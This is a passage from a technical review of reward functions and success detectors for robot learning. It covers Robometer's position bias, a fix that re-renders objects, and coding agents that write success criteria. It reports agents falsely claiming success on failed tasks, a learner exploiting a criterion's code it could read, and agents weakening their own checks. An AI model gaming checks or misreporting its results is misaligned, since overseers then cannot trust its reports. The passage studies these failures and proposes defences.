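2. Label each attempt a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the proposed reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher, on average, than the attempts they could replace.

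In their studies, this took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. A simulator can supply the labels, and for a physical robot, a person can label the attempts by watching the videos.

The fourth step takes some judgment. In one stacking task, the robot was told to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a slightly different red cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by position rather than colour, so when it stacked the decoy, it usually did so instead of stacking the correct cube. Decoy stacks therefore had to be compared with correct stacks rather than with all attempts.

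Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in one position, whichever cube was there. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase decoy stacks only if the decoy was in that position. When it was, decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69%. When the researchers swapped the cubes, decoy stacks fell from 18% to 0%. They also fell to 0% in a third arrangement, where the near-red decoy was in the favoured position but a blue cube replaced it in half the episodes. Robometer scored blue stacks so low that, on average, stacks made with the cube in the other position scored higher.

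The swap is the most informative result because the same model, task and training method produced a good or bad policy depending on where the cubes were. A designer who had tried only the arrangement that produced the good policy would have had no reason to doubt the reward.

Luo and colleagues made two of the check's nine correct predictions after training. The check can detect a failure only if someone has already defined and labeled it and the starting policy already produces it, so it does not replace a separate measure during training.

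### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, the program copies the scene, returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and renders new images for Robometer to score. If the robot opened the upper drawer and the instruction didn't name it, the new images show that drawer back in its starting position, so the robot appears to have achieved nothing.

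This lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The average for successes stayed at about 0.61. Training on the re-rendered images then raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points, similar to the results of training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, wrong-drawer failures were 10.8%, although the researchers ran those trials after the others rather than interleaving them.

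Rendering the images again without moving anything did not help, so the improvement came from putting the objects back. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, made the robot worse. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer. Under this rule, successes fell to 25 out of 512.

The repair needs a simulator that can reset individual objects and re-render the scene, so it cannot supply rewards during training on a physical robot. It also hides some kinds of damage. If the robot knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer, the program stands the glass back up before Robometer scores the images.

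The evidence for both the check and the repair is narrow. It covers two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and the hardware trials cover only the drawer. The partly open upper drawer may also have made the mistake unusually easy to make. Nobody knows how often wrong-object failures grow this way in ordinary use.

### Detectors and written rules compared

Trained detectors can judge outcomes that are hard to describe in code, such as a draped cloth or a book in any free slot. The people who supply the examples don't need to program, and a team can add a task without installing a new sensor. For the cloth task, Singh and colleagues also tried a written reward based on the distance between the gripper and its final position. The arm moved straight to that position without draping the cloth. This was a weak baseline because the reward measured nothing about the cloth,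 but a better rule would have been difficult to write.

A written rule has the advantage when a direct measurement is available. Luo and colleagues' true-completion reward is a written rule based on the position of the middle drawer, and it produced more success than either general model. A position sensor could provide this measurement on a real cabinet. However, the rule doesn't take the upper drawer into account. After training on it, the share of attempts that pulled the upper drawer further out, including successes that opened both, rose by 5 percentage points. With Robometer's probability as the reward, that share rose by 15.7 points.

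A trained detector's errors are also harder to predict. A designer who reads a finger-gap rule can see that it will miss thin objects. Robometer scored one cube position higher than another, and this bias was visible only in scored attempts, not in its instruction or code. Retraining a detector can remove old errors and introduce new ones, so the designer has to repeat the near-miss tests after every update. Camera images also give little information about force or grip firmness, a limitation that *Robometer* acknowledges.

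A small detector built for one task may be a better choice than a large general one. For their second drawer layout, Luo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 384 labeled attempts, most of them by policies from earlier in the project.

| Reward, second drawer layout | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 |
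| Small classifier | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| Robometer multiplied by the classifier | +15.5 | −0.6 |

Adding Robometer to the classifier brought no measurable benefit. The classifier's labels came from the simulator, so on a physical robot a person or a sensor on the drawer would have to judge those 384 attempts.

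## Letting coding agents write the criterion

A *coding agent* is a language model that can write programs, run them, read the results and revise them. Some teams now have such agents write the success criterion. The designer supplies examples of success and failure and sets requirements for accuracy and speed, and the agent chooses the measurement and threshold. Unlike a trained success detector, the resulting program has rules a person can read, although it often calls a trained vision model to find objects in the camera image.

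### Ranking rewards by a separate score

Much of this work follows the pattern of *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023). *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of coding agents in robotics, describes Eureka's procedure. A language model writes 16 candidate reward functions, and a policy trains on each in simulation. The model then receives statistics on how each part of the reward behaved during training and writes another batch.

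The search does not rank candidates by the rewards they pay out. If π_R is the policy trained on reward R, and F is a separate score for how well a policy does the task, the search keeps the candidate with the highest

F(π_R)

The language model wrote the rewards but not the success criterion, F. If F measured whether the robot held a block, a reward that taught the robot to toss the block could return high values and still score poorly on F. Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of tasks across 29 environments.

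But if F is wrong, the search selects for the error. Li and colleagues report on BIRD, a comparison of methods of this kind. In its simulated humanoid walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 policies scored above 75% of a reference reward, and two human raters judged all nine unnatural. On Meta-World, a set of simulated arm tasks, the benchmark's score correlated with people's ratings of task completion at 0.78, but on the humanoid benchmark the correlation was only 0.26.

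### Building a criterion from labeled examples

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) put coding agents in charge of physical robots at eight stations, each with two arms and its own agent. In the first stage, the agents used feedback from people to write code for the success criterion, the safety limits and a routine for resetting the scene. The researchers then froze this code, and in the second stage the agents used it to improve policies.

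People record a few minutes of successes and failures and set targets for precision, recall and delay. *Precision* is the share of detected successes that are real, and *recall* is the share of real successes that the criterion detects. The coding agent writes the criterion as a yes-or-no reward and keeps revising it to meet the targets.

One criterion had to detect whether the strap of a zip tie passed through its head. The agent used SAM3, a vision model that outlines objects described in a text prompt. It tried different prompts, cropped the images and adjusted depth thresholds to remove the background. It also compiled the code to meet a limit of 150 milliseconds, about four and a half steps of a policy that acts 30 times a second. The final criterion checks the geometry in two camera views to prevent false positives, since a strap lying in front of the head can look threaded in one view.

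For inserting a pin into a 4 mm wide hole, the agent wrote a criterion that combined the alignment of the pin and hole in the image, the height of the gripper and an estimate of the contact force. Each measurement can reveal failures that the others miss. For example, a pin resting beside the hole may look aligned from one angle, but the gripper will be too high.

People also set aside labeled zip-tie images as a test. The agent could study its mistakes on them, but could not train on them or change how the score was calculated. An agent that revises its code after studying those mistakes is still partly fitting the code to the test, so a second set of images, used only once at the end, would give a less biased estimate of how well the code works on new images.

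Tuning prompts has a similar weakness. In simulated kitchen scenes, SAM3 found the right object in up to 14 of 20 cases with the original names, and in up to 17 after an agent rewrote the prompts. One rewrite shortened "cream cheese stick" to "stick", which worked in the test scene but would presumably also pick out a wooden stick.

### What the 99% success rate counts

Xiao and colleagues report that the agents developed policies with a 99% success rate on physical tasks that included inserting pins, pushing a T-shaped block into position and cutting a zip tie. They count a rollout as a success if the robot completes the task within a fixed number of retries, in this case eight. If the robot had eight independent tries, a 44% chance of success on each would be enough:

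1 − (1 − 0.44)⁸ = 0.99

The tries are not independent, because the policy can respond to what went wrong in earlier ones. Xiao and colleagues argue that recovering from failure matters in real use. Their argument is reasonable for a pin the robot can pick up again, but less so for a part that breaks on the first bad try.

Retries, like repeated checks, give the criterion more chances to be wrong. If it passed 3% of failed tries at random, a policy that never inserted a pin would still pass in 22% of rollouts with eight tries each.

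The researchers describe no separate human check of the successes on the physical robots, and they do not report the finished criteria's precision or recall. The 99% is therefore most safely read as the share of rollouts that passed an agent-written criterion. Nothing in the paper suggests that the robots learned to pass without doing the task, and the pin criterion would be hard to pass that way. But the agents had spent hours searching for policies that passed, and such searches tend to increase false positives. A person could check 100 randomly chosen passes for each task in an afternoon.

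The search also had a demanding stopping rule, which for pin insertion was 50 successes in a row. A policy with a true success rate of 95% has an 8% chance of doing this in any one block of 50 episodes, and an 80% chance of doing it at least once in 20 separate blocks. Running a fresh set of episodes after the search stops would avoid this upward bias in the measured success rate.

For the simulated kitchen tasks, Xiao and colleagues used the benchmark's own success check for the final score. They also removed functions that would have given the agents' programs the true positions of objects.

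### Rewards that run but teach nothing

An agent can write code that runs without errors but gives the robot nothing useful to learn from. In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) had language models write entire training problems for simulated robots, including what the robot senses, what it can do, what earns reward and what ends an episode.

Their system, ARPG, first states the objective, then chooses the variables, sets the constraints and finally writes the reward, so each step can build on the ones before it. If the model reports low confidence in a step, another agent reviews it against a checklist. The researchers compared ARPG with two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, over ten runs per task.

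A trained policy passed if at least 16 of 20 test episodes met criteria not used in training. For lifting, the object had to stay more than 4 cm up and within 5 cm of its goal throughout the last second.

| Task | Claude Code: code ran / policy passed | Codex: code ran / policy passed | ARPG: code ran / policy passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walking | 9 / 0 | 8 / 4 | 9 / 9 |
| Humanoid walking | 9 / 0 | 5 / 1 | 7 / 4 |
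| Reaching | 10 / 3 | 3 / 2 | 9 / 9 |
| Lifting | 9 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 9 / 4 |

Claude Code would have matched or beaten ARPG on every task if the only criterion were whether the code ran. ARPG and Codex used GPT-5.2, while Claude Code used Sonnet 4.6, so Claude Code's results reflect a different model as well as a different method.

Je-Gal and colleagues read some of the failed programs. Several lifting programs rewarded height above the object's starting position, but ended the episode when the object fell below an absolute height of −0.05, 0.25 or 0.32 metres, depending on the run. The programs did not define where zero was. If zero is the tabletop, a small cube resting on the table is already below the 0.25-metre threshold, so every episode ends at once. If zero is the floor, a cube that falls off the table never gets below −0.05 metres, so the code does not detect the drop. This error differs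 from the one in Popov and colleagues' Lego reward, which measured from the wrong point on the brick.

Other programs withheld the lifting reward until a separate test had detected a grasp. In one of them, with h as the height gained in metres and G equal to 1 if the grasp test passed and 0 otherwise, the reward for lifting was

G × tanh(h / 0.06), plus 2G if h is above 0.04

A robot holding a block 5 cm up earns a reward of 2.68 if the test recognises the grasp and nothing if it does not. This condition prevents the robot from earning the reward by knocking the block upwards. But a robot that rarely passes the grasp test gets almost no sign that lifting is worthwhile. Under the researchers' own marking scheme, such a condition is acceptable only if the robot also earns a reward that rises smoothly as it approaches and grasps the object.

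A reward for four-legged walking had a similar fault. It multiplied forward speed by scores for facing the right way and staying upright, so a robot with both scores at one half earned a quarter of the usual reward for moving. Standing still with perfect posture earned 1.7 per step. Walking well would have earned more, but the reward gave an untrained robot little incentive to start walking.

These faults mostly stop a robot from learning, but a fault in some walking programs could reward the wrong behaviour. These programs left unclear whether "forward" meant the direction the robot was facing or a fixed direction in the world, so a robot that had turned round might earn reward for walking away from its goal. The researchers did not correct the faults one at a time and retrain, so their explanations of the failures are plausible but untested.

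Review by another agent fixed faults but also introduced new ones. In an audit of 50 humanoid runs, the reviewing agent intervened 60 times, covering seven checklist items each time. Its revisions fixed 130 faults, left 74 in place and introduced 30. An agent's revisions therefore need the same repeat testing as a person's.

### A higher reward for worse walking

Total reward is also a poor guide when the agent can change the reward. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) describes more than 70 experiments on a simulated four-legged robot that had to follow commanded speeds over rough ground. A person set the broad goals, while Claude edited the reward, launched the training runs and decided what to try next.

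The best configuration had a total reward of 153.4 and a velocity error of 0.263. The agent then raised the weights on following the commanded motion from 7 and 3.5 to 8 and 4. Total reward rose to 174.1, but velocity error also rose, to 0.282. If nearly all the reward came from those two terms, multiplying them by 8/7 would have raised the total to about 175 without any change in the robot's behaviour. An agent that ranked its experiments by total reward would have chosen the worse policy.

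Velocity error does not depend on the reward weights, so it allowed a fair comparison. It also revealed a problem with policies trained with another learning method, which survived most episodes by standing still. A criterion based on survival would have counted them as successes, but their velocity error was above 1.4. They also earned little reward, which indicates that they had failed to learn.

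In another failure, heavy penalties for poor height, tilt and contact force caused the robot's body to hit the ground in every episode. The agent later used the same height and tilt penalties in one of its best configurations, with a much smaller contact penalty and other changes, so whether a penalty is too harsh depends on the rest of the reward.

The agent used velocity error to choose among dozens of configurations, so the best result probably overstates that configuration's performance slightly. A simulated measure can also miss problems that appear only on hardware. Li and colleagues describe a reward that Eureka found in simulation, with no safety instruction and no variation in the simulated physics. The resulting policy did not walk on a real four-legged robot.

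### Separating the writer from the optimiser

An agent that writes the criterion and also tries to pass it can easily improve its score by weakening the criterion. Even if it never does this, it may misread the task and write the same mistake into both the criterion and the policy.

In SEAR, a benchmark that Li and colleagues describe, an agent practising simulated tasks had to build its own success detector, and it tuned a check for placing objects on 16 episodes. The check later registered success in 699 rollouts and was wrong in 91% of them. Each false success ended the attempt and was stored in the agent's memory as a fact. The run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%. This is only one run, but it shows how badly a self-made criterion can fail when nobody tests it on independently labeled attempts.

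In PyRUA-DataFarm, another system in the review, one agent role writes the success check, and the system freezes it before another role writes the program that does the task. That program must succeed from new starting positions, and a separate reviewer examines every recorded episode. Policies trained on 100 of these simulated episodes succeeded in 93 of 100 trials on physical robots, compared with 84 for policies trained on the same number of human demonstrations. The result shows that this arrangement can produce good training data, but not how much separating the roles helped, because there was no version in which one role did everything.

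Freezing the code stops an agent from editing the criterion, but the agent can still learn the criterion's quirks. Li and colleagues measured this effect in a controlled study on RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks. One learner could read the criterion's code and detailed scores, while the other was told only whether each attempt had passed. The researchers compared the two on 16 tasks whose criteria disagreed with the written instructions.

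| How the researchers judged the attempts | Learner that could read the criterion | Learner that saw only pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| By the original criteria | 51.6% | 27.8% |
| By criteria rewritten to match the instructions | 45.0% | 47.2% |

Access to the criterion nearly doubled the score without making the learner any better at the tasks as written. It therefore helps to hide the criterion's code as well as freeze it.

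An agent still needs good feedback to find its mistakes. In another RoboDojo experiment, programs that an agent had revised using only basic outcome reports succeeded 15.3% of the time on new layouts, compared with 54.2% for programs revised with camera video and records of the joints' movements. These results come from one development session per task and type of feedback, but they suggest giving the agent detailed recordings of each attempt while keeping the criterion's code where the agent can't access it.

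The agent's own report should not decide the final result either. In *RUIBench* (2026), 82.1% of Claude Code's failed episodes and 70.9% of Codex's ended with the agent claiming to have finished. In an analysis of 23 tasks, a fresh judge that saw only the final images the agent had already received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents had therefore often missed evidence of failure in those images. A judge must also accept real successes, because one that rejected everything would catch every false claim.

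The same thing happens on physical machines. Li and colleagues describe one that takes apart electric-car batteries. In one set of tests, 11 of 13 failures were false reports of success, in which the agent had listed screws as removed when they were still in place.

*CodeActionBench* (2026) leaves the final judgement to a hidden program, which scores each attempt after it ends and never returns the result to the agent. The researchers can then compare that score with the agent's own claim.

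A hidden program can still be wrong, so someone has to test it too. In the project Gym-Anything for Robotics, an agent tried to break 25 newly built simulations using only actions the robot was allowed to take, and it found a real defect in about three-quarters of them. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) audits existing benchmarks. Before reporting a fault, the auditors run the benchmark's unmodified code on a state that can really occur, and a person decides from the instruction and the scene whether the robot has done the task.

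Such faults can change which method appears best. Li and colleagues summarise an earlier audit of seven simulated benchmarks that found 22 bugs and four design limitations. One check counted a bottle as placed in a bin when the robot had knocked it off the table. Other bugs gave robots the wrong instructions or starting positions. After the auditors' corrections, one method's success rate on a group of tasks rose from 0.4% to 53.2%, which moved it from last place to first.
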